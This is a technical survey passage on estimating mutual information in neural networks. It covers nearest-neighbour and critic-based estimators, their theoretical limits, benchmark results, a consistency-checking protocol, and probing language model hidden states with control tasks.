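Passing the shuffling check does not show that a network has learned anything about the target. In *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets*, one wide network trained on random labels predicted the true class of only 15.9% of test inputs, but its activation patterns still had an estimated 2.433 bits of information about the class, compared with 2.535 bits after normal training. Some of the 2.433 bits may be bias, since the network had about one distinct pattern for every four samples. But inputs of the same class also lay close together in this data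 set, so any fine division of the input space carries real information about the class.

### Nearest neighbors

Replacing vectors with codes discards information. Nearest-neighbor estimators avoid this by using the vectors directly. Points lie close together where the probability density is high, so these estimators use the distance from a point to its $k$-th nearest neighbor to gauge the density around it.

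One could estimate the three entropies separately in this way and combine them. *MIC* (2008) explains why this works poorly. The $k$-th neighbor is typically much farther away in the joint space of $X$ and $Y$ than in either space alone, and the errors depend on these distances, so they would not cancel. Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, in *Estimating Mutual Information*, therefore used the same distance for all three terms. Their method, known as *KSG*, has three steps:

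1. For each sample, find the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbor in the joint space, where the distance between two samples is the larger of their distances in $X$ and in $Y$.
2. Count the samples that lie closer than this in $X$ alone ($n_x$) and in $Y$ alone ($n_y$).
3. Average over all samples:

$$\hat I=\psi(k)+\psi(N)-\big\langle\psi(n_x+1)+\psi(n_y+1)\big\rangle.$$

The digamma function $\psi$ is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers, so each sample contributes roughly $\ln\frac{kN}{n_xn_y}$. Suppose one of 10,000 samples has 200 neighbors in $X$ and 200 in $Y$. If the variables were independent, about $200\times200/10{,}000=4$ samples would be neighbors in both. With $k=4$, that sample contributes $\ln 1=0$. If the sample had 20 neighbors in each space and still 4 in both, it would contribute $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats.

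In tests by Kraskov and colleagues, the estimator gave zero for independent variables, apart from random fluctuation, in every dimension they tried, so it lacks the upward bias of counting. It tends to underestimate strong dependence because it treats the density as uniform within each neighborhood. When $Y$ almost determines $X$, the samples lie along a thin curve or surface that fills only a small part of the neighborhood, but the estimator treats them as spread evenly throughout it.

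The formula also limits the estimate to at most $\psi(N)-\psi(k)$, because the $k-1$ samples closer than the $k$-th neighbor are always counted in both $n_x$ and $n_y$. For 10,000 samples and $k=3$, the limit is 8.3 nats. *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables* (2014) proves a general version of this limit. When each variable is a single number, an estimate within $\varepsilon$ of the true value $I$ requires a number of samples that grows at least as fast as $e^{I-\varepsilon}$.

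High dimension also makes mutual information hard to estimate. *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019) cites a result that the bias shrinks at about $N^{-1/(d_x+d_y)}$, where $N$ is the number of samples and $d_x$ and $d_y$ are the dimensions of the two variables. At that rate, halving the bias takes 4 times as many samples when both variables are single numbers and 1,024 times as many when they have ten dimensions in total. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, no feasible number of samples would noticeably reduce the bias, unless the states lie close to a surface of much lower dimension.

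Identical vectors can also distort the KSG estimate. In five small networks in *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets*, between 23% and 78% of the test inputs produced exactly the same activations as another input, so their nearest neighbors were at distance zero. The KSG estimate fell to between −3.07 and 0.15 bits, while counting gave 0.39 to 0.91 bits. Repeated runs of a language model from one prompt also produce identical vectors, because the runs share one hidden state until the first random token.

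### Trained critics

A third group of estimators trains a neural network, called a *critic*, to distinguish real pairs of state and target from shuffled ones. Mutual information measures how far the distribution of real pairs differs from that of shuffled pairs, so a good critic can be turned into an estimate. Let $g(x,y)$ be the critic's score for a pair, $\mathbb{E}_P$ an average over real pairs and $\mathbb{E}_Q$ an average over shuffled ones. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, compare several formulas. MINE, short for Mutual Information Neural Estimator, uses

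$$I_{\text{MINE}}=\mathbb{E}_P[g]-\ln\mathbb{E}_Q[e^{g}],$$

and NWJ, named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, uses

$$I_{\text{NWJ}}=\mathbb{E}_P[g]-\mathbb{E}_Q[e^{g-1}].$$

With exact averages, neither expression can exceed the true information for any critic, so training adjusts the critic to maximize them. Both reach the true information when the critic has learned the *density ratio* $r(x,y)=p(x,y)/(p(x)p(y))$, which is how many times as common a pair is among real pairs as among shuffled ones. The critic's best score is $\ln r$ for MINE and $\ln r+1$ for NWJ.

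In practice, sample averages replace the exact ones. Wunder, Groß and colleagues (2021), in *A Reverse Jensen Inequality Result with Application to Mutual Information Estimation*, point out that this biases MINE, because the logarithm of a sample average is, on average, lower than the logarithm of the exact average. MINE subtracts that logarithm, so its estimates tend to be too high for a given critic. NWJ avoids this bias because it doesn't take the logarithm of the average, but its bound is generally looser for an imperfect critic.

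Both also have large random errors, because rare events dominate the average of $e^g$. Suppose $X$ and $Y$ are always identical and take each of 22,026 values equally often, so their mutual information is $\ln 22{,}026 \approx 10$ nats. Among shuffled pairs, the density ratio is 22,026 if the two values match and 0 if they don't. Its true average is 1, but about 96% of batches of 1,000 shuffled pairs contain no match and give an average of 0. A batch with a single match gives an average of about 22.

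Song and Ermon proved that this problem is general. Even with a perfect critic, the variance of the NWJ estimate from $n$ shuffled pairs is at least

$$\frac{e^{I}-1}{n}.$$

The same holds for MINE as $n$ becomes large. To prove this, note that the ratio $r$ averages 1 over shuffled pairs, so its variance is $\mathbb{E}_Q[r^2]-1$. This equals $\mathbb{E}_P[r]-1$, because weighting shuffled pairs by $r$ turns them into real pairs. By Jensen's inequality, $\mathbb{E}_P[r]$ is at least $e^{\mathbb{E}_P[\ln r]}$, so the variance of $r$ is at least $e^I-1$, where $I$ is the mutual information in nats. At 10 nats, reducing the variance of the estimate to 0.01, a typical error of 0.1 nats, takes about 2.2 million samples. At 20 nats it takes about 49 billion. An imperfect critic can have a lower variance, but only by giving a looser bound.

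InfoNCE, from work on contrastive predictive coding, trades this variance for bias. It takes a batch of $n$ real pairs and compares the score of each with the scores of the same $x$ paired with every $y$ in the batch:

$$I_{\text{NCE}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{e^{g(x_i,y_i)}}{\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{g(x_i,y_j)}}\right].$$

The numerator in InfoNCE is also one of the $n$ terms averaged in the denominator, so the fraction cannot exceed $n$ and the estimate cannot exceed $\ln n$ nats, or $\log_2 n$ bits. With a batch of 1,024, the limit is 10 bits, even if the true information is 100 bits. Doubling the batch raises the limit by 1 bit but quadruples the number of pairs the critic scores. An InfoNCE estimate close to the logarithm of the batch size therefore mostly reflects the batch size.

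Song and Ermon proposed SMILE, which limits the influence of rare pairs by clipping:

$$I_{\text{SMILE}}=\mathbb{E}_P[g]-\ln\mathbb{E}_Q\big[\text{clip}(e^{g},e^{-\tau},e^{\tau})\big].$$

Clipping replaces any value of $e^g$ outside the range from $e^{-\tau}$ to $e^{\tau}$ with the nearest end of that range. A smaller $\tau$ lowers the variance but can increase the bias. Clipping also removes the guarantee that the estimator gives a lower bound, since cutting off large values can make the subtracted term too small and push the estimate above the true mutual information.

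These errors do not always cancel when researchers only compare estimates. Two independent copies of a pair of variables have exactly twice the mutual information of one copy. Song and Ermon tested this with images and found that, when the information was high, critic-based estimates were often hardly larger for two copies than for one. A researcher comparing a short horizon with a long one, or one layer with several, could see the same effect and wrongly conclude that the longer horizon or extra layers added no information.

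### A limit on every guaranteed lower bound

Better formulas can't remove all of these difficulties. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit for any procedure $B$ that turns $N$ independent samples into a number. Their condition is that $B$ must be a reliable lower bound for *every* distribution, meaning that it is at or below the true information with a probability of at least 0.99. The theorem then states that for any distribution and any $N\ge 50$, with a probability of at least 0.96,

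$$B\le 2\ln N+5\ \text{nats}.$$

With a million samples, the highest lower bound we can guarantee is therefore 32.6 nats, or 47 bits, even if the true mutual information is thousands of bits. Guaranteeing a lower bound of 100 nats would take more than $10^{20}$ samples.

The proof starts from the fact that the mutual information between discrete variables cannot exceed the entropy of either one, so a guaranteed lower bound on mutual information is also a lower bound on entropy. (Continuous variables reduce to this case because their mutual information is the largest value, or the limit, obtained by dividing them into bins.) We can alter a distribution with a huge number of values by sorting them from most to least probable, keeping the probabilities of the first $kN^2$ values, for a constant $k$ of about 70, and spreading all the remaining probability evenly over the next $kN^2$. The altered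 distribution has only $2kN^2$ values, so its entropy is at most $\ln(2kN^2)$, which is just under $2\ln N+5$.

The change is almost never detectable from a sample of size $N$. The altered values and the values they replaced each have a probability of at most $1/(kN^2)$, so the sample is very unlikely to contain any of them twice, by the same calculation as in the birthday problem. When none of them repeats, the two distributions produce the same patterns of counts with the same probabilities. The procedure's output must stay below $2\ln N+5$ for the altered distribution, so it will nearly always stay below that for the original as well.

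This result contradicts a theorem in the original MINE paper that the number of samples needed for accurate estimates grows only polynomially. McAllester and Stratos traced the contradiction to an error in the theorem's proof, which applied a standard inequality to an exponential using the range of the exponent instead of the range of the exponential.

The theorem does not rule out accurate estimates without such a guarantee, or guarantees that rely on knowledge of the distribution. It also does not matter for small quantities. With 100,000 samples the limit is 28 nats, or 40 bits, while a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit.

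### Subtracting one prediction loss from another

McAllester and Stratos suggest giving up the guarantee and estimating the information as a difference of entropies, $H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)$. One model $q(y)$ learns to predict the target without the state, and another model $q(y\mid x)$ learns to predict it from the state. The estimate is the first model's average loss minus the second's:

$$\hat I=\mathbb{E}[-\ln q(Y)]-\mathbb{E}[-\ln q(Y\mid X)].$$

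Each loss is a *cross-entropy*, which is never lower than the corresponding true entropy. Cross-entropies are easy to measure on new data because they are ordinary averages. If no single loss exceeds $F$, the average over $N$ samples is within $F\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2N)}$ of its true value with probability at least $1-\delta$. With $F=20$ nats and 100,000 samples, this margin is 0.09 nats at 95% confidence. The error does not grow exponentially with the mutual information.

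But subtracting one upper bound from another gives neither an upper nor a lower bound. A poor model without the state makes the estimate too high, and a poor model with the state makes it too low. McAllester and Stratos estimated 120 bits of information between related news articles and 55 bits between English sentences and their German translations. For shuffled pairs, where the true value is zero, they got −2.4 and −2.6 bits. The measurements of how information grows with text length used the same kind of subtraction.

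### The cross-entropy bound

The subtraction becomes a lower bound if the entropy of the target is known. For any predictor $q$,

$$I(X;Y)\ \ge\ H(Y)-\mathbb{E}[-\log q(Y\mid X)].$$

Song and Ermon attribute this bound to Barber and Agakov. The bound holds because the expected loss equals $H(Y\mid X)$ plus a nonnegative penalty for any difference between the predicted and true probabilities. The gap between the bound and the true information is exactly the average penalty.

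In the earlier yes-or-no example, the more likely answer always had a probability of 80%, and the state carried 0.278 bits of information about the answer, which had 1 bit of entropy. A predictor that always identifies the more likely answer and assigns it a probability of 0.8 has an average loss of 0.722 bits, so the bound equals the true information. An overconfident predictor that assigns 0.9 has a loss of 0.786 bits, which lowers the bound to 0.214 bits. Assigning 0.99 raises the loss to 1.340 bits and lowers the bound to −0.340 bits. All three predictors have the same accuracy of 80%, so accuracy cannot replace the loss in this formula.

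The loss must be measured on held-out data, meaning runs not used to train the predictor. A large predictor can memorize the targets in its training data, so its loss there can fall below $H(Y\mid X)$, in which case the bound no longer holds. The average loss on held-out data still has sampling error, so a cautious researcher subtracts a margin from the bound. A low or negative bound does not show that the state lacks information, because the predictor may be too weak to extract it.

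### Why a target with few values is easier

It is realistic to assume the target entropy is known when the target has few values. For 64 values and $N = 100{,}000$ samples, the plug-in estimate of $H(Y)$ has a bias of $-63/(2N\ln 2)$, or −0.0005 bits. This is about 250 times smaller than the 0.116-bit bias of counting pairs with 256 codes, and it is conservative because it lowers the bound. The predictor can read the full hidden state instead of a code, because it has to learn only 64 probabilities for each state, not the distribution of the states.

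The exponential problems also disappear, because mutual information with a 64-valued target cannot exceed $\log_2 64=6$ bits. The limit of McAllester and Stratos therefore does not matter, and neither does the InfoNCE ceiling when batches are much larger than 64. The variance that makes MINE and NWJ unreliable also stays small. For a target with $K$ values, the variance of the average density ratio over $n$ shuffled pairs is at most $(K-1)/n$, so with $K=64$, 6,300 pairs keep it to at most 0.01.

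Mutual information is easier to estimate when the target is the model's next token. The model computes the probability of every token given its complete state, so researchers can calculate exactly how much uncertainty about the next token remains for each prompt. They then have to estimate only the average of this uncertainty across prompts and the overall entropy of the token.

None of this helps when the target is a long passage. Ten tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 can have an entropy of up to 170 bits, and no sample can cover more than a tiny fraction of the possible passages. Researchers then have to replace $H(Y)$ with the loss of a second model, which removes the guarantee. They can avoid this by choosing a simpler target, such as the final answer, the type of the next event or a coarse range of lengths, but then they measure only the information about that target.

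### When the true value is infinite

If $X$ is a continuous variable and a network computes $Z$ from it without noise, the mutual information between them is usually infinite, so there is no finite value to estimate. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) mentions the simplest case, in which the two variables are identical. Each decimal place of a number between 0 and 1 provides 3.3 bits, and a real number has infinitely many decimal places.

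*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) shows how estimates break down as mutual information approaches infinity. Two normally distributed variables with correlation $\rho$ share $-\tfrac12\ln(1-\rho^2)$ nats, which is infinite when the correlation is 1. A correlation of 0.999999 corresponds to 6.56 nats, and every further 9 adds about 1.15 nats. In the ordinary 32-bit number format, rounding alone causes errors in the correlation roughly as large as the gap between 0.999999 and 1, so a computer can hardly distinguish 6.56 nats from infinity.

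A common solution is to add random noise to the activations, which makes the mutual information finite, but the result then depends on how much noise is added. For a single normally distributed activation with variance 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives 2.3 nats, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 gives 4.6 nats, although the network is the same. Dividing the activations into bins causes a similar problem, because the result depends on the bin width.

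Between one random token and the next, a language model computes its hidden states deterministically from discrete text. A hidden state can therefore contain no more information than the entropy of that text. This entropy is finite for texts of limited length, and so is the mutual information between two layers or between the states at two positions. Estimators designed for continuous variables, however, treat the observed vectors as a sample from a smooth density. Song and Ermon point out that treating the same finite data as discrete or as continuous gives different values of the mutual information. An estimate of the information between two layers can thus depend more on the noise, the bins or the number of samples than on the model.

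## Simulations with a known answer: which estimators work

Nobody knows the true mutual information between a language model's hidden state and its later output, so researchers test estimators on artificial data for which a formula gives the true value. In these tests, most estimators are accurate when the information is below about 2 nats and the data have a simple form. Otherwise they fail, with some giving a twentieth of the true value and others giving 45 times the true value.

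### How to build data with a known answer

The simplest test data are pairs of normally distributed numbers. With a correlation of 0.991, the two numbers in a pair share 2 nats of information. Information from independent pairs adds up, so two vectors built from 64 such pairs share 128 nats.

Researchers can then change the data's distribution without changing the mutual information by applying an invertible transformation to either variable. The mutual information stays the same because neither the transformation nor its inverse can add any. Foresti and colleagues used trained neural networks with invertible outputs to spread normally distributed pairs over shapes such as two interlocking half-circles.

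Pairing real images by a controlled rule makes the data more realistic. For example, each pair can be two different handwritten images of the same randomly drawn digit. If each image reveals its digit and the images have nothing else in common, they share exactly the entropy of the digit, which is $\ln 10$, or about 2.3 nats. Replacing the second digit with a random one in a fixed fraction of pairs lowers this to another known value.

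### The 2026 benchmark

In July 2026, Foresti and colleagues compared seven estimators on these kinds of data. KSG and WKL use nearest neighbors, and WKL estimates each entropy separately. MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE train critics. The other two are variants of MINDE, which uses a diffusion model, the type of network used in many image generators.

MINDE adds random noise to $X$ in gradually increasing amounts. At each noise level $t$, a network learns the *score*, which is the direction in which the probability density of the noisy $X$ rises most steeply. The network learns one score with access to $Y$, written $s_c$, and one without it, $s_u$. If $Y$ carries no information about $X$, the two are identical. Otherwise their squared difference, added up over all noise levels, gives the estimate:

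$$\hat I=\frac12\int_{t_0}^{T}\mathbb{E}\,\lVert s_c-s_u\rVert^2\,dt.$$

This version is called MINDE-C. MINDE-J adds noise to both variables together. Neither has a built-in ceiling like that of InfoNCE.

The table gives the average estimates, in nats, over ten runs with normally distributed data:

| Estimator | True value 2, one dimension, 100,000 samples | True value 8, four dimensions, 100 samples | True value 8, four dimensions, 100,000 samples | True value 128, 64 dimensions, 100,000 samples |
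|---|---|---|---|---|
| KSG | 2.00 | 3.35 | 7.38 | 4.95 |
| WKL | 2.00 | 8.35 | 8.23 | 60.73 |
| MINE | 1.98 | 6.22 | 6.66 | 9.51 |
| NWJ | 1.97 | 5.05 | 5.71 | 5.84 |
| InfoNCE | 1.80 | 5.09 | 5.95 | 6.24 |
| MINDE-C | 1.97 | 360.22 | 7.81 | 99.58 |
| MINDE-J | 1.97 | 46.75 | 7.82 | 103.14 |

InfoNCE's estimate stopped at 6.24 nats, the maximum it can return with a batch of 512. KSG's estimate fell from 8.93 to 4.95 nats as the true value rose from 16 to 128. WKL's estimates averaged 60.73 nats, with a standard deviation of about 24 nats between runs. MINDE came closest to the true value in 64 dimensions but was by far the worst estimator with 100 samples.

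MINDE's overestimates come from squaring the difference between two estimated scores. If the true information is zero, any difference between the scores' errors makes the estimate positive. MINDE can also miss information, because its integral has to start at a small amount of noise $t_0$ instead of at zero. When one variable nearly determines the other, much of the information lies in fine detail that even this noise erases.

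Diffusion models also take a lot of compute to train. Foresti and colleagues trained a network with 11,000 parameters for 10,000 steps on the synthetic data. For handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels, they needed 14.4 million parameters and 500,000 steps.

An estimator's accuracy can depend as much on the form of the data as on the amount of information. When Foresti and colleagues gave every coordinate of the 64-dimensional data a uniform distribution, the true value stayed at 128 nats but MINDE-C's estimate fell from 99.58 to 50.08. Estimates can also be inaccurate when the true value is low. At a true value of 1 nat, InfoNCE was off by 0.02 nats on normally distributed data but by 0.56 on data bent into an S-shaped ribbon.

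No class of estimator performed best in every simulation, because the classes differ in what, if anything, they have to learn. Nearest-neighbor methods require no training and need few samples, but they rely on distances, which become uninformative in high dimensions. A critic has to learn only what the two variables share, while a diffusion model has to learn the whole distribution, including details of one variable that are unrelated to the other.

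Foresti and colleagues used a neural network to compress color photographs to 512 numbers each, and paired the photographs by class. The critics were within 0.05 nats of the truth, while MINDE-C failed numerically and KSG exceeded the time limit. With 16 numbers per image, KSG was within 0.01 nats. On raw images of digits paired by brightness, where the true value was 5 nats, MINDE-C had the smallest error, at 0.93 nats, compared with 2.30 for MINE and 3.49 for NWJ.

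One of the synthetic tests resembles predicting a small set of answers from a hidden state. It divides a continuous variable into equally likely bins and uses the bin as the second variable. With 10,000 samples and a true value of 2 nats, the errors were 0.03 nats for both KSG and InfoNCE, 0.06 for MINE, 0.15 for MINDE-C and 3.49 for MINDE-J.

### A protocol that can refuse to answer

With real data, the error of an estimate is unknown, so researchers need another way to detect a wrong one. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) develops a protocol for critic-based estimators that tests each estimate for consistency and sometimes gives no number.

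The protocol assumes that the two variables share information in only a few dimensions, though the variables themselves may have many. To test this, Abdelaleem and colleagues passed correlated pairs of numbers through fixed random neural networks to produce two vectors of 500 numbers each, which always shared 4 bits of information. When the 4 bits came from ten pairs, a few hundred samples were enough to recover them. When they came from 100 pairs, the critics recovered only part of the information even with about 100,000 samples, and with 500 pairs the estimates stayed far below 4 bits. Each of the 500 pairs contributes only 0.008 bits, which is too little to distinguish from chance correlations.

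The protocol has five steps:

1. Choose a critic made of two networks, one for each variable. Each network compresses its input to $k$ numbers, and the critic's score is the sum of their products. InfoNCE is the recommended starting point. If its estimate approaches the ceiling, use a larger batch or a version of SMILE that adds noise to the compressed numbers.
2. Train the critic and track the estimate on held-out data. This estimate rises at first and then falls as the critic memorizes its training data. Take the estimate on the *training* data at the moment when the held-out estimate peaks.
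3. Repeat this on the whole data set, on two random halves, on three thirds, and so on up to ten tenths. Average the estimates for each number of subsets, $\gamma$.
4. Increase $k$ until the estimates stop rising.
5. Fit a straight line to the estimates as a function of $\gamma$, giving more weight to larger subsets. Report its value at $\gamma=0$, with the prediction interval from the fit.

The last step corrects the bias by extending the line to $\gamma=0$, which corresponds to unlimited data because the size of each subset is inversely proportional to $\gamma$. For example, if the full data set gives 3.8 bits, the halves average 3.6 and the thirds 3.4, the line reaches 4.0 bits at $\gamma=0$. The extrapolation is valid if the bias is inversely proportional to the sample size.

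This condition fails if the estimates follow a curve instead of a line, so Abdelaleem and colleagues also fit the quadratic $a_2\gamma^2+a_1\gamma+a_0$. If $|a_2/a_1|$ exceeds 0.1, they drop the smallest subsets and fit again. If that leaves only divisions into five subsets or fewer, the protocol gives no result. It should also give no result if the estimates from small subsets lie systematically below the fitted line. They added this check after another estimator passed the curvature test with an estimate of 1.14 bits when the true value was 4 bits.

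On the data with ten underlying pairs, the protocol gave 4.1 ± 0.2 bits from 256 samples. KSG gave between 1 and 2.8 bits on the same kind of data, and the two versions of MINDE gave 131 and 412 bits from 16,384 samples. On noisy images of handwritten digits, the protocol gave 3.13 ± 0.12 bits, against a true value of 3.32. One training run on these images took about 20 seconds on a GPU, so the whole procedure should take roughly 15 minutes.

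The intervals reflect scatter between subsets but not error caused by a weak critic. With 16,384 samples instead of 256, the estimate for the ten-pair data was 3.7 ± 0.1 bits, which is more precise but three margins of error below the true value. On a spiral-shaped data set with a true value of 1.02 nats, a small critic gave 0.69 ± 0.04 and passed the curvature test, while a wider critic gave 0.99 ± 0.05. The rule can also reject good estimates, as when it flagged as unreliable an estimate of 1.02 ± 0.07 nats that matched the true value. A researcher should therefore repeat the procedure with a larger critic even when the first result passes every check.

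### Tests on sequences

Predictive information is hard to estimate by counting, because the number of possible pasts and futures grows exponentially with their length. *Optimal Causal Inference* (Crutchfield and Ellison, 2007) reduced this number by merging pasts that predict the same future into one state.

One test source, the Golden Mean Process, emits 0 or 1 with equal probability, except after a 0, when it always emits 1. In the long run, one third of the symbols are 0 and two thirds are 1, so a single symbol has an entropy of 0.918 bits. The next symbol has 1 bit of entropy after a 1 and none after a 0, so the entropy rate is 0.667 bits per symbol. Only the latest symbol matters for the future, so the predictive information is $0.918-0.667\approx0.252$ bits.

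Still and colleagues generated 100 symbols, which gave $M=96$ overlapping windows of three past and two future symbols. From the estimated information they subtracted

$$\frac{k^L-1}{2\ln 2}\cdot\frac{N_c}{M}\ \text{bits},$$

where $k^L=4$ is the number of possible futures and $N_c$ the number of states. Each additional state costs 0.023 bits, so it must add at least that much information to be worth including. The corrected information peaked at two states, the true number. For a second source, in which 1s occur only in runs of even length, it peaked at three, which is correct for windows this short.

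This correction has nearly the same form as Miller–Madow, but merging pasts into states makes it smaller. The Golden Mean Process has five possible three-symbol pasts but only two states, which reduces the correction from 0.113 to 0.045 bits. The test shows that the method can work with very little data, but it covers only one short series from each of two simple sources.

In *On Predictive Information in RNNs*, Dong, Oktay and colleagues (2019) applied critic-based estimators to the hidden states of recurrent networks, which carry information about the past in a fixed-size vector. They trained the networks on the simulated motion of a spring subject to random forces. For this process, a formula gives the maximum information a state can contain about the future, given how much it contains about the past.

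Dong and colleagues added normally distributed noise to the hidden states. Knowing the noise distribution let them calculate lower and upper bounds on the information about the past without training a critic. To estimate information about the future, they used InfoNCE because NWJ and another critic-based estimator had higher variance and more bias. The critics soon memorized the training data and overestimated the information, so Dong and colleagues stopped training early and reported estimates from separate test data. Their estimates matched the formula for optimal states. Networks trained without noise fell short of that optimum because they kept information about the past that did not help predict the future.

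*How Patterns Dictate Learnability in Sequential Data* (Morawski, Després and Rehm, 2025) compares five critic-based estimators, including MINE, NWJ, SMILE and InfoNCE, on the information between five past steps and the next ten in Gaussian processes. For one process with a true value of 0.51 nats, the estimates ranged from 0.48 to 0.50. For a periodic process with a true value of 12 nats, they ranged from 1.7 to 4.5, even though each step was a single number.

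The estimates were also less accurate in higher dimensions when the true value was moderate. With five numbers per step and a true value of 2.5, the estimates were 2.2 to 2.3. With 20 numbers per step and a true value of 2.9, they were only 1.2 to 1.8.

Morawski and colleagues had more success estimating how many past steps a process depends on, which does not require knowing the exact amount of information. They simulated processes in which each step depended on the previous 5 or 10, and estimated how much the predictive information grew with each additional past step. The growth fell to almost zero at the correct length in both cases. The method became unstable for much longer pasts, and in another experiment it gave negative values, which are impossible.

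### What carries over to language models

An estimator's failures in simulation are a safer guide to its performance on language models than its successes. An estimator that misses most of the information in 64 normally distributed pairs is unlikely to do better on a hidden state of 4,096 numbers. One that is accurate on normally distributed data may still be inaccurate on a language model, since changing only the distribution of each coordinate can halve an estimate.

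The 2025 protocol's main assumption is that the shared information has few dimensions. Targets with few possible values meet it, because $K-1$ probabilities capture all the information the hidden state contains about an answer with $K$ possible values. But the function that computes these probabilities from the state may still be too complicated for a critic to learn.

Consistency checks also work on real language models because they don't require knowing the true value. Besides shuffling and subsampling, researchers can add increasing amounts of noise to the hidden states. The true information cannot rise as noise is added, by the data-processing inequality, so an estimate that clearly rises must be wrong.

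The benchmarks also draw every sample independently, but samples from language models are rarely independent. Hidden states from neighboring tokens or from repeated runs of one prompt resemble each other. Researchers therefore have to keep all samples from a prompt together when they divide the data into subsets or hold some out. Otherwise, a critic can score well by recognizing prompts from its training data.

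### Planting a known amount of information

Researchers can test an estimator on real activations by creating a target whose relation to the activations they control. In one method, suggested by the pairing rules of Foresti and colleagues, they collect hidden states from many texts and divide the texts into two equally common classes, such as those ending in "the" and those ending in "a". They then give each text an artificial label that matches its class with 80% probability. Different texts almost always produce different hidden states, so the state identifies the class and carries 0.278 bits of information about the label. With 64 equally common classes and a label that is replaced at random half the time, it carries 2.06 bits.

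The difficulty of estimation depends on how the texts are divided into classes. If they are divided by whether they contain an odd or even number of commas, the true value is still 0.278 bits, but the class may be much harder to extract from the state. An estimate near zero would then show a limit of the estimator, since the state still contains the information.

Another method alters the hidden states themselves. Choose a direction in the space of activations, remove each state's component along it, and insert a random number $W$ plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed with mean zero, the altered state carries

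$$\tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{\text{variance of }W}{\text{variance of the noise}}\right)\ \text{bits}$$

about $W$, because the rest of the state is independent of both. A variance ratio of 3 gives 1 bit. Spreading 4 bits over 10 directions and then over 500 would test how much the estimator depends on low-dimensional structure. The formula applies only to the altered state. If the model continues its computation from there, later layers can carry at most this amount about $W$ and may carry less.

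A test with planted information should use the same layer, number of prompts, critic and stopping rule as the real measurement. Researchers would plant several known amounts of information, including zero, and repeat the test many times for each. The runs with zero show how large an estimate can arise by chance, and the others show how much of the planted information the estimator recovers. If it recovers only half of a planted 0.2 bits, a real estimate of 0.1 bits could also be too low. Even if it recovers the planted information well, it could miss information in the real measurement, because the model may encode its later output in a form that is harder to read than the planted signal.

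## Probes and their controls

Mutual information cannot distinguish a hidden state that stores only the question 17 × 24 from one that already stores the answer, 408. To distinguish them, a measure must specify what the probe can compute from the state.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define such a measure. It starts from a family $\mathcal V$ of predictors, such as all linear probes. Each predictor $f$ turns an input $x$ into a probability distribution $f[x]$ over the target, and also has a distribution $f[\varnothing]$ for when there is no input. The lowest average loss that the family can reach with the input is

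$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big].$$

$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)$ is the lowest average loss without the input. Usable information is the difference:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X).$$

The family of predictors must include ones that ignore their input. If a predictor in the family can output a distribution for some input, the family must also contain a predictor that outputs that distribution for every input. Linear probes satisfy this condition because their weights can be zero. The condition ensures that usable information is never negative, and that it is zero when the input and target are independent.

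If the probe family contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. When the target takes a limited number of values, ordinary probes can match its overall frequencies without any input, so the first term is $H(Y)$. Usable information then cannot exceed mutual information, and the cross-entropy bound on mutual information is also an estimate of usable information.

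Computation can increase usable information. Suppose a hidden state contains two independent fair bits, $a$ and $b$, and the model will later write "yes" exactly when they differ. A linear probe on $a$ and $b$ cannot beat a constant prediction of 50%, so the state has 0 bits of usable information for that probe. If the next layer also computes the product $ab$, a linear probe can extract the full 1 bit, because $a+b-2ab$ is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. A probe with its own hidden layer could extract that bit from the earlier layer.

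The data-processing inequality still holds here, because the mutual information is 1 bit in both layers. The inequality limits what a reader with unlimited computing power can learn, whereas usable information also depends on how much computation the reader still has to do. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. Decrypting the message adds no Shannon information about its topic but makes the topic far easier to predict for any reader who cannot break the code.

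Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove a limit on the estimation error when the predictors' log-probabilities are bounded. This limit typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$ for $N$ samples, and it is larger for more flexible families of predictors, which can fit chance patterns in the sample.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe learns from labeled examples, so a high score could reflect what the probe has learned instead of what the hidden states make accessible. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this effect on ELMo, a language model built from recurrent networks. In their main task, a probe used each word's hidden state to predict its part of speech, such as noun or verb, from 45 possible tags.

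The control task assigns a random tag to every distinct word and uses it wherever that word appears, so "dog" might be tagged as a verb in every sentence. ELMo could not have learned these random tags in training, so a probe can succeed only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. Even a probe that memorizes every tag it sees fails on words that are not in its training data.

Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. For a linear probe on ELMo's first layer, it was $97.2-71.2=26.0$ percentage points. The larger probes in the table have one hidden layer:

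| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Replacing the linear probe with the largest probe raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and by 21.6 points on the control task. The small gain on the real task may therefore come from memorization. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced accuracy on the real task and made the probe much more selective. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, is often used to restrain probes, but it did not help here. With 40% dropout, the largest probe had a selectivity of 4.1.

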